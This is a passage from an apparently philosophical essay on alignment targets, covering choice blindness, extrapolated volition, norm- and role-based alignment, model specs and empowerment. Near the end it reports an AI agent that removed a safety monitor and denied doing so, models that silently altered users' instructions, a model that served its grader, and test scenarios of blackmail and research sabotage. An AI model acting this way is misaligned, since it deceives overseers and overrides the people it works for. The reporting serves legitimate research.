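After a swap, most people still explained their choice. Some gave reasons they could not have had when choosing, such as the woman's dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. But some people described the face they had actually picked, for example by praising the woman's smile when the one in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. The original choice had therefore left a trace, at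 least in them. Johansson and colleagues draw a lesson Churchland would have liked, warning scientists not to tie the technical concept of intention too closely to common sense.

Moral opinions ought to be harder to swap than photographs of strangers, which people may not pay much attention to. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When they turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came off and exposed reversed versions of some statements beside their old ratings. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted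 to. The researchers then asked people to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. Even when their original answer was at the end of the scale, participants missed the reversal 31% of the time. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better than the rest at noticing reversals, although politically active people were better at noticing them on current issues than on general principles.

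Hall and colleagues suggest that the results may show a flexibility that is sometimes a virtue, because people should be open to changing their minds about hard questions. They resist the conclusion that an opinion someone can swap without noticing was never a real opinion, because it would mean that about half of Swedes have no real view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also don't want to blame the questionnaire, since it was much like the ones most survey research depends on. An eliminativist will prefer to say that the opinions were never real, but she then has to explain the reversals that participants did notice.

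### What remains after a week

For extrapolated volition, it matters most whether the new view lasts. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people at Lund University mark their views on 12 political issues on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers aloud, while the others also had to give reasons. Everyone answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The table gives the share of these later answers that fell on the opposite side of the scale from the person's first answer.

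| Original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 11% | 12% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect somewhat. People were less confident about the answers they let pass than about those they corrected, so some of these opinions might have moved anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the tablet altered answers at random. People accepted about half of the alterations, so roughly 26% of all altered answers were on the opposite side a week later, compared with 12% of the others. About one alteration in seven therefore put someone on the other side of a political issue for at least a week. The average shift was about 13 points on a 100-point scale after a few minutes and about 5 points after a week.

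Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who only confirmed it moved about 17 points towards it, while those who also argued for it moved about 26. But the people who gave reasons also corrected slightly more of the alterations, and across all altered answers they did not move significantly more than the others. Strandberg and colleagues replicated their findings with 232 more people. They also cite a 1954 experiment in which people who argued aloud for an estimate about the future came to agree with it more than people who only listened. It seems fairly likely, then, that arguing for a view makes people hold it more firmly, wherever the view came from.

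In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently but wrongly rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it by the wrong movement, and that this changed their later preferences.

### Failed replications and surviving preferences

Not every change in preference lasts. Strandberg and colleagues report that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a 2014 study of faces, found changed preferences soon after the swap but none a week later. Changed political opinions may last longer because people have more to say in their defence.

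Voting intentions are harder to change, at least in some countries. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered Swedish voters' survey answers during an election campaign so that they seemed to belong to the opposite political camp. The voters detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some then reconsidered how they would vote. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried the same thing in Argentina just before the 2015 presidential run-off. In face-to-face interviews, 56 people missed 60% of the changes, but none switched candidate. About 3,100 people finished an online version. Of those whose answers were altered, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

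The online version was a weaker test because it moved answers only just past the midpoint and didn't ask for arguments. The interviews did ask for arguments, and some people explained that the questions had missed what mattered to them about the candidates. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in altered answers, even those they didn't correct, so perhaps they had partly noticed that something was wrong.

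Accepting a false answer doesn't always erase the true one. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that after researchers altered people's ratings of how sympathetic they found someone, most people could still recall their original ratings, including those who hadn't noticed the change. But *Self-delivered misinformation* suggests that accepting a false answer can distort memory. When people in a memory study overlooked a change to their own answers, 68% of their later answers moved in the direction of the change, while only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all.

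A realist can fairly say that many people had a preference all along and temporarily lost sight of it. This fits the people who recalled their ratings and the Argentines who kept to their candidate. It is less convincing for someone in the park who argued for the opposite of her view and might have kept believing what she had argued if the researchers had not explained the trick. The experiments therefore show that explaining one's views can change them and that people can't reliably tell when this has happened, but they don't show that people have no values.

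### One person, many endpoints

The order of the questions could affect the simulated person's answers, even though nobody would play card tricks on her. An AI that extrapolated what she would want if she knew more would tell her about any trick, but she would still have to consider some question first. By the time she reaches the second question, she has already defended an answer to the first, which she may have held only weakly. Surveys often get different results when researchers change the order of the questions.

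A simple mathematical model, the Pólya urn, shows what could happen. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is put back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises to two thirds. After thousands of draws the share of red balls hardly changes, but where it settles depends on the early draws, and every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Suppose drawing red stands for Maria giving a reason in favour of state surveillance, and drawing blue for giving one against. If every reason she gives makes her more likely to give another on the same side, she will eventually reach a stable view, but a second simulation of her may reach a quite different one. Someone who saw only the first simulation would think it had shown what she really valued.

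Whether people are like the urn depends on whether small differences grow or fade. In Strandberg's experiment, the average shift fell from 13 points to 5 in a week. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would be under one point after three weeks, and two simulations that began with different questions would converge. But the participants presumably spent most of that week thinking about other things, whereas the simulated person would keep building on her earlier arguments. Nobody has measured what happens to a person's views in those conditions.

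If the differences do grow, Maria has many extrapolated volitions, and there is no single thing she would want on reflection. This would be a problem even if folk psychology were true and she had real values today. Yudkowsky partly anticipated it when he wrote that versions of Fred with slightly different histories would probably design different AIs, and that different definitions of volition might each lead to a different stable result.

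### Pooling the results

The obvious remedy is to run the process many times and combine the outcomes. Yudkowsky later described his goal in similar terms in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where the AI superposes "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and follows whatever has the most coherent support. A person is in reflective equilibrium when her principles and her judgments about particular cases fit together, so that more thinking no longer changes them.

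To average the results, someone must decide how often to use each starting point. Suppose that Maria ends up opposing surveillance in 80% of simulations that begin with questions about privacy, and in 30% of those that begin with questions about crime. If half the simulations begin with each topic, she opposes surveillance in 55% of them. If a quarter begin with privacy and the rest with crime, she opposes it in only 42.5%, and the AI favours surveillance. Maria's brain doesn't contain the correct proportions, so whoever chooses them decides for her whether the AI counts her as opposed.

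A more cautious rule is to keep only the conclusions that nearly every simulation reaches. The AI would then take no position on surveillance, but it would probably still learn that Maria doesn't want it to kill her. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to require more agreement for acting than for refraining, and to leave options open where humanity's future course is unpredictable. The rule also suits an eliminativist, who can count how often an output recurs without saying that it expresses a desire.

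The cautious rule is the better of the two, but agreement between simulations shows only that a conclusion survives the changes the designers thought of making. If every simulation takes place in the same comfortable room, the simulated people may all neglect those who are cold and hungry. The rule also leaves many questions open, and an AI that stays out of a dispute about surveillance still affects the outcome.

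### Governing how preferences change

Ordinary AI systems already affect what people want, even without simulating centuries of thought. In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper for a machine ethics workshop, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that alignment should mainly be about governing this influence. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. All of these change over time, and people partly construct them by acting, using tools and answering questions. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. On this view, asking Maria what she wants can change what she wants.

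Kanwal and Tran borrow their framework from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. In a standard alignment model, an AI's action changes the world, and the result is scored against a fixed preference. In their model, the action also changes the person's preferences, so designers have to consider the whole path those preferences take. Kanwal and Tran want that path to stay coherent, endorsed by the person on reflection, based on good information, and protected against manipulation. They also want it to leave the person able to act when the future is uncertain.

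Choice blindness shows why endorsement isn't enough. The people in the park who argued for reversed opinions endorsed them sincerely and gave reasons. But they weren't properly informed, because they had a false belief about what they had written a few minutes earlier. *Depolarizing American voters* describes a harder case. During the 2016 American presidential race, false feedback about their own answers made voters see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, at least for a short time. A rule against manipulation would forbid this, even though many people would welcome the change and some of the voters might have approved of it even after learning about the deception.

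Kanwal and Tran accept that some shaping of preferences is legitimate. Schools teach children to be fair, and public health campaigns discourage smoking. An assistant that gradually weakened Martin's craving might therefore be acceptable, especially since he wants to quit. But if it could make him either a contented non-smoker or a man who enjoys one cigar a month, and he would endorse either result afterwards, someone would still have to choose between them, because the criteria "coherent" and "endorsed" aren't enough to decide between two good outcomes.

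Unlike extrapolated volition, the proposal doesn't need a final answer about what people want, only a way to detect how an AI is changing them. This makes it more useful to anyone who doubts folk psychology. Researchers could give an assistant to a randomly chosen half of a large group, then compare the two halves' answers and choices a year later. Even an eliminativist could interpret the results, because a difference between the halves would show the assistant's influence whether or not people have desires. She would still need some other basis for saying which changes are bad.

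## Social norms and written rules as the alignment target

An eliminativist could base alignment on a community's norms. People who disagree about religion or state surveillance mostly agree that nobody should talk through a film, and they glare at anyone who does. Others can observe this disapproval, so norms look like a safer target than values to someone who doubts that people have values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, make the fullest proposal of this kind in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They want to do without two assumptions that alignment researchers usually make, that an agent maximises a reward and that a society shares a set of values.

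They think societies hold together despite disagreement about fundamentals because people have ways of handling conflict, such as courts and good manners. They therefore reject coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on the idea that enough knowledge and thought would remove moral disagreement. They would rather ask how people who will go on disagreeing can live together.

### Doing what someone like me would do

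Leibo and colleagues start with how people make decisions, using three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this? The person's answer to the third question is their decision.

To turn this into a working model, they suppose that each person has a long-term memory, a "global workspace" that holds whatever is relevant to the current decision, and something like a language model, which continues a text in a likely way. Suppose Alice's workspace contains "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples", and she sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely continuation is that Alice eats the apple, so she eats it. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, the likely continuation changes and she eats the banana. A memory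 that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect here, but it would also change what she does with apples in other situations.

Alice chooses between the apple and the banana by doing what Alice would do, without working out how good each would be. If she recalls something often enough, her network absorbs it and she no longer has to bring it to mind. A long-standing vegetarian, for example, walks past a sign about cheap meat without weighing anything up. Leibo and colleagues claim only that people choose as if they asked themselves the three questions, not that they silently ask them.

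### From a norm to a joke without swear words

They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, such as shaking hands with the right hand. A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys social approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared across a large group of strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. On this definition, the sanctioning has to be conventional, but the behaviour can be fairly rare. If most people in a town drop litter, but passers-by regularly scowl at them for it, the town has a norm against littering.

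Leibo and colleagues contrast an app that helps people write comedy with one for kindergarten teaching. Suppose a user asks each for a joke about a king who falls into a pond. Adults in many places disapprove of swearing in front of small children, largely because the adults they grew up with disapproved of it. The kindergarten assistant can answer the first question, about its situation, with "a teacher is preparing something for five-year-olds" and the second, about its role, with "I am a teacher's helper", so it writes a joke without swear words. The comedy assistant could be the same language model, but its user is an adult who has opened a comedy app, and comedy writers swear. We could reasonably question a complaint from him about swearing in the joke.

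Neither assistant needs to know what the user or the children value. Some cases are harder, such as when a kindergarten teacher asks the comedy app for a joke for her class. The app and the request suggest different norms, and the assistant has to decide which apply. People may also be outraged that an app with norms unlike their own exists, and letting users choose their app doesn't address that outrage.

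Leibo and colleagues think that language models have made it unrealistic to fear an AI misunderstanding a wish, as in the story of King Midas. Early alignment researchers worried about how to tell a cleaning robot that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a phone. Now we can tell it to clean as a human janitor would. They think an AI that misbehaves has usually lost track of its role. This was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because the model that Højmark and colleagues found serving its grader instead of its users doesn't seem to have lost track of its role.

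### Preferences that come from behaviour

Leibo and colleagues think that people often like a kind of music because they listen to it, rather than the other way round, as we normally suppose. When someone who grew up with sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music asks herself what kind of person she is, she remembers listening to it happily many times and enjoying dance music only a few times. She concludes that she prefers folk music, and acts on that preference from then on. Leibo and colleagues quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, more than the reverse.

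The word "happily" matters a lot here, since it suggests that she enjoyed the music before she concluded anything about herself. But the choice blindness experiments support the general idea, since people moved towards answers they had never given. If behaviour shapes preferences like this, people may come to prefer the new habits after an AI changes their daily routines, and their preference will be poor evidence that the change was good. Norms have the same problem, because people tend to regard whatever is common around them as right.

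### Can we do without reward?

Leibo and colleagues think that their theory and theories based on reward can both fit all the evidence, but that theirs is simpler. To show that theirs can explain as much, they imagine a text that gives the goal of a game as maximising some quantity, describes the current state of the game, and ends with the question of what the player does next. A powerful enough predictor will answer with the move that maximises the quantity. So a predictor with the right text in its workspace can predict whatever a reward theory predicts.

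This proves too much, because a powerful predictor would have continued the text just as well if the stated goal had been to minimise the quantity or to move at random. Observed behaviour can't support a theory that would fit any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has a similar structure, with a planner in place of the text. To predict what Alice will do, we need to know what is in her workspace and what her network has learned, and we use this information where we previously used the reward function.

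Leibo and colleagues first argue that their theory is simpler because both theories need a network full of common sense, but only the reward theory also needs a reward function. They compare reward functions to the epicycles that Ptolemy added to make his astronomy fit the observations. They are right that reward functions are notoriously hard to design. But a theory with fewer parts can still take more information to state. A reward function may take a few lines, and if adding it allowed a much smaller network, the reward theory would be shorter. Leibo and colleagues also assume that their network's choices reflect "reasonably sensible and stable preferences", which is a large assumption for a theory that is supposed to explain where preferences come from.

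Their second argument is better. A reward theorist has to take people's tastes as given or add something to explain them, such as slow evolution that sets the rewards for faster learning. A theory in which people pick up tastes from those around them explains the taste for Mongolian music more directly.

Leibo and colleagues' theory is worse at explaining why Mike Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever when everything in their past suggested they would retreat. Leibo and colleagues could reply that their theory is about people, and that it allows for influences with no social origin, such as the pain of touching a fire. They concede, though, that it suggests no immediate role for dopamine. A model of people's manners and musical tastes therefore seems able to do without reward, but it is much less clear that a model of hunger, or of Martin's craving for a cigarette, could.

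### Approval is an attitude

The definition of a norm mentions approval and disapproval, which are mental states. An eliminativist might instead define a sanction by its effect, as any response from other people that makes a behaviour rarer. But a school's ban on a novel may lead more pupils to read it, and the ban is still a sanction against reading it.

Leibo and colleagues mention that people within one society usually agree about which remarks express moral outrage, even when they disagree about whether the outrage is justified. The finding suggests a better repair, which is to train a classifier on these shared judgments and define a sanction as whatever it identifies. This definition requires people to sort remarks the same way, but it doesn't require an attitude behind each remark. For example, an official who fines people for littering upholds the norm even without caring about litter.

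Goals are harder to remove. In the model, Alice's role may bring to mind goals such as making money or getting famous. Leibo and colleagues stress that such goals are expressed in words and vary with the situation, unlike a number to be maximised. But a goal that stays in Alice's workspace and guides her actions is very close to what folk psychology calls a desire.

The model suits a realist surprisingly well. Alice's memory that Bob asked for the apple meets Ramsey, Stich and Garon's conditions for a belief, because someone could delete it without changing her other memories, and it has an effect only when she recalls it. Once her network has absorbed a memory, that memory no longer meets these conditions, and she is more like Network A. Read literally, the theory therefore eliminates reward but keeps at least some beliefs.

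Leibo and colleagues follow the philosopher Richard Rorty in denying that their theory describes how humans "really are", and they judge it by its usefulness. Their position is close to the stance view, except that Dennett predicts people's behavior by assuming they are rational, while Leibo and colleagues assume people are playing a part. An eliminativist can use the theory, but not as evidence that desires don't exist.

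### An assistant for a slave society

Leibo and colleagues admit that people in the past considered slavery appropriate. An assistant aligned with the norms of white Charleston in 1850 would have answered all three questions correctly and still have written notices offering rewards for runaways.

A system that counted everyone's preferences would at least have registered that many enslaved people wanted to be free, although a defender of norms can reply that slaveholders' preferences would have caused trouble for it too. Enslaved people's disapproval carried little weight in Charleston's norms, because anyone who voiced it risked a whipping. Norms reflect the disapproval that people can safely express, which seems a serious drawback of replacing attitudes with public behaviour. An eliminativist who can't appeal to what enslaved people wanted could still point to their injuries and to the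 doors they weren't allowed to open, but would then be relying on something other than norms.

Leibo and colleagues do have a standard for criticising norms. They call appropriateness "pathological" when it fails to promote collective flourishing, by which they mean roughly that people cooperate, adapt and innovate. Slavery fails this test if everyone's flourishing counts. But then the norms the assistant should follow are chosen according to a value, flourishing.

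They can also say that norms change, sometimes fast. They cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25%. AI could make such changes harder. Suppose a town has 100 people and 100 assistants, the assistants always follow the majority, and their behaviour counts for as much as a person's. Dissenters would need a quarter of 200, which is half the people in town. With 300 assistants, they would need all 100 people. Current training methods add to the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that these methods rely on judgments collected at one time, and that the model doesn't update automatically as society changes.

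In 2025 Leibo and several of the same co-authors developed the proposal in a paper that compares social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt. They reject the assumption that rational people would converge on a single ethics under ideal conditions, and they attribute the search for shared values to it. Their design principles are to fit each system to its context, let communities customise it, keep adapting it, and divide authority over it among many bodies. Dividing authority is the most useful of these principles against slavery, since one body can restrain another. But it doesn't guarantee protection, because the higher authority may side with slaveholders. In 1850 the United States Congress passed a law requiring the return of people who had escaped to free states.

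### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) also rejects preferences as the target and replaces them with the standards appropriate to a social role. An AI that does one job should meet the standards for that job, and a general assistant should match the ideal of a good assistant. These standards can differ from what people currently approve of. For example, a judge who takes bribes is a bad judge even in a city where every judge takes them and nobody minds.

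On this view, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises it, a rater's pick is a judgment about whether a response is good of its kind, and researchers have misdescribed what raters do. A rater who loves filthy jokes can still mark the clean one as better for a kindergarten, and her pick is better evidence of what suits a kindergarten than of her own taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are only data from which a machine learns the standards for such judgments. This explains rating better than the account Smart and colleagues found in most alignment papers, which uses preferences as a stand-in for values.

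Judging that something is a good joke for children is still a mental act, so raters' judgments still depend on folk psychology. The standard itself depends on it less, because a written list of what a kindergarten joke must avoid would still exist if everyone who agreed to it left the room.

However, a role can be bad in itself. There were presumably standards for being a good overseer on a plantation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer this objection because they want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, and enslaved people would hardly have agreed to that role. But negotiators need something to negotiate for, and if they have no wants, someone else would have to specify their interests.

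### A fixed floor

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that even a fair negotiation may endorse bad values if the parties hold them. It proposes a minimum standard that no community can lower, under which an AI should aim at competence, constrained by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within these limits, communities can choose the language, manners and trade-offs between legitimate values.

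They want to check each part against something other than people's approval. For accuracy, researchers can compare an AI's forecasts with what happens. An AI is honest, roughly, if it doesn't make statements that its own probabilities indicate are false or misleading. If it internally gives a claim a 20% chance but tells a user that the claim is almost certain, it has broken this rule. Researchers can test for that without knowing what the user believes, which makes this definition attractive to an eliminativist. The word "misleading" is an exception, because whether a statement misleads depends on what the user believes.

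Honesty has to be a constraint rather than an aim to be weighed against others, because lying can sometimes improve outcomes. Inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to keep taking it, so an AI optimized only for outcomes would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan would let an assistant write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. They concede that absolute honesty is utopian, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a pitch. They say the working standard should be stricter than the surrounding society's and become stricter as institutions allow. That is sensible, but it makes the minimum standard of honesty depend partly on local norms.

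Competence depends more openly on folk psychology, because Kazeev and Phan want to judge advice by its results and let the user's goal determine which results count. For a business plan, the result that counts might be whether the business survives. For Martin, it could be a steady supply of cigarettes or a month without any, and the assistant can't tell from the floor which of these is his goal.

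Lawfulness doesn't help much with slavery either, because slavery was lawful. Kazeev and Phan use the term mainly to mean that rules should be predictable and apply to everyone, and they don't require an AI to carry out every lawful request. An assistant could therefore refuse to write a notice about a runaway enslaved woman. But if it helped her escape, it would be helping her break the law. Kazeev and Phan say that unjust laws are a separate problem.

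### What OpenAI means by "intent" and "care"

Companies already write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The middle column below follows Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

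| Value | What OpenAI wants the model to do | What this assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it | They have intentions and values |
| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety limits and allow for foreseeable consequences | They can be hurt |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about | Very little |
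| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | They understand and choose |
| Care | Attend to the circumstances of those affected, follow social and professional norms, and do reliable work | They have circumstances and norms |

OpenAI explains "care," the most emotional-sounding of these words, almost entirely as conduct, so a model could satisfy it without feeling anything. "Intent" depends much more on folk psychology, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation of its approach.

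OpenAI's instruction to follow the user's intent might work even if there were no intentions. Many recipes tell cooks to sear meat to seal in the juices. Searing doesn't seal in anything, but it does brown the meat, which improves the flavour. Similarly, a language model has been trained on millions of passages in which people talk about what someone meant, and it can usually do what those people would call following the user's intent. The cook goes wrong when she reasons from the theory. If she roasts a seared joint for an extra hour, trusting the seal to keep it moist, the meat will dry out. OpenAI wants its rule specifically for unfamiliar situations, where a model following it also has to reason from a theory of what intentions are.

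In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to more information or a chance to think. If he is about to send an angry email that he may regret, it can raise the point, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made. The model can use extrapolated volition to work out what to ask the user, but he still gives the answer. An eliminativist can accept this rule much more easily, because it amounts to following the instruction unless the user withdraws it after seeing something relevant. However, the model can still influence his answer by choosing what to show him.

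Written rules can also condemn what a community accepts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) declared human safety and human rights "paramount", and Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves these red-line principles unchanged. An assistant that obeyed them would have refused to work for a slaveholder. But the quality of a rule depends on who writes it, and a company in Charleston in 1850 would have written a different one.

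### Rules on paper and models in use

OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, measured a more ordinary kind of unfaithfulness. He gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that two parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or changed the instructions without saying so. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 43% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%. The other 13 averaged 6%, though Google's Gemini 4 Neon reached 14% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol 12%.

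The test compares one text with another, so it doesn't require a view about what managers want. This also limits it as a test of faithfulness to intent, because some managers may have welcomed a softer clause, though they would almost certainly have wanted to be told about it. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model's replies in about three quarters of cases included an admission that it had substituted its own judgment. These admissions are weak evidence of why the model made the changes, because people in the choice blindness experiments also gave fluent explanations for choices they had never made.

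AlShikh's figures don't show that Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why, is to blame for these results, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differ in far too many other ways. The constitution might still play a part. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and a model with a strong character might be more willing to overrule a client. The constitution is also full of folk psychology about users. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should attend to people's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing.

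### Teaching a model the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on values adds a good deal to training it on good behaviour. If words like "values" named nothing, we might expect it to add little. The Anthropic study used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind 22% of the time.

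They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a very similar temptation and didn't give in. The rate fell only to 15%. They then had the model write its examples under extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to discuss its ethics and values as well as behave properly. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

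A different set of examples worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, in line with the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%. They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them written to resemble the tests. This reduced the rate in the blackmail test from 65% to 19%.

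The reasons may not have caused the improvement, since the better examples may have been better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues also got a substantial improvement by adding descriptions of software tools to their safety training, which has nothing to do with reasons, and the tools were of no use for the tasks. The "reasons" are the explanations the assistant gives to the user, so the study doesn't show that the model acts on them. Lindsey wrote later in 2026 that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly.

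Leibo and colleagues' three questions fit some of these results. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in science fiction tend to. In effect, its behavior reflected a different answer to "what kind of person am I?" The stories about well-behaved AIs changed its predictions of what an AI would do.

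A realist may say that the reasons gave Claude a general value instead of a set of habits. An eliminativist can say that a reason carries more information than an example. Suppose we tell the kindergarten assistant not to swear because children repeat what they hear. It can work out that it also shouldn't write a funny song about climbing onto the roof, since children copy that sort of thing too. It couldn't have learned this from a list of forbidden words. But if a reason contains a mistake, such as a false claim about people's desires, the model will apply that mistake in situations that a bare rule would never have covered.

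## Preserving people's options as the alignment target

An AI could avoid relying on claims about people's desires by preserving what they are able to do. Some economists turned to a similar idea when experiments cast doubt on their theory of what people want. Standard welfare economics judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and assumes that these don't depend on how the options are presented. But in a 1990 experiment, two groups of students had the same options, to go home with a coffee mug or with money. Students who had just received a mug and were asked about selling it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students asked to choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12.

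### The rational agent inside the shell

Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, so their target is much like Gabriel's informed preferences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who endorses the practice. They argue that it pictures each person as a rational agent with true preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes, and that nobody explains the psychology of the agent.

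Infante and colleagues discuss a study in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even with the delivery time held constant. The time of day is a poor reason for choosing differently, but we can't tell from this whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice is the mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. Someone who buys the same electricity on a more expensive tariff has made one, because we can rank the tariffs by price without asking her anything.

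Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without the inner agent. He relies on structural rationality, which roughly concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well she reasons. This makes purification less mysterious, but consistency alone can't determine which preference to keep, since a worker who always picks apples is no more consistent than one who always picks Mars bars.

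### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without assuming that anyone's preferences are coherent. His basic principle is that more opportunity is better for a person than less. A cafeteria that sells apples and Mars bars is better for a worker than one that sells only apples, at any time of day, because she can still have the apple. In Sugden's view, she is responsible for what she chooses.

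Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* points out that the best explanations of human decisions may not involve coherent preferences, and it seeks a case for markets that would hold even then. This doubt is milder than eliminativism because it allows that people want things, even if what they want changes, as when a worker wants an apple at one o'clock and a Mars bar at five. Sugden's later paper, *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (2016), analyses a whole exchange economy in terms of the opportunities it offers.

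The principle is less helpful if the cafeteria replaces its Mars bars with soup, because neither menu then includes everything on the other. It also doesn't help the director decide how to arrange the food, since moving the apples to the front leaves every option in place. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes a related point that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made in an exchange with Sugden. Sunstein's point was that people will sometimes agree afterwards that they are better off whichever way they were nudged, so choosing between the nudges requires some judgment about their welfare. This seems right when something has to go at the front. An AI assistant is in the director's position whenever it decides what to mention first.

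In *Opportunity, not Welfare*, Van Emmerick and Dold argue that law and economics should adopt the criterion, because people's preferences also vary with legal arrangements. *Taking psychology seriously* calls it a step in the right direction but says it still draws too little on psychology. For example, Martin, the smoker who wants to quit, would gain a new opportunity from a cigarette machine in his hallway, but he would probably pay someone to take it away.

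### Counting options in bits

The closest equivalent in AI research is empowerment, which measures how much a person's available actions can affect what happens next. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the largest amount of information that someone's actions can carry about a later state of the world:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

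Here *A* is the person's sequence of actions and *S* is the state of the world some number of steps later. H(*S*) is an observer's uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the actions. "Max" means the highest result across all ways of choosing among the actions.

Suppose Maria can walk to any of eight rooms. If she picks one at random, an observer's uncertainty about where she will be is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Knowing which way she walked removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If someone locks six of the rooms, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the two remaining doors are faulty, and one time in ten she ends up in the other room, an observer who knows her action is still uncertain by about 0.47 bits, so her empowerment is about 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. If an assistant wheels her around all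 eight rooms in an order she can't influence, her empowerment is zero.

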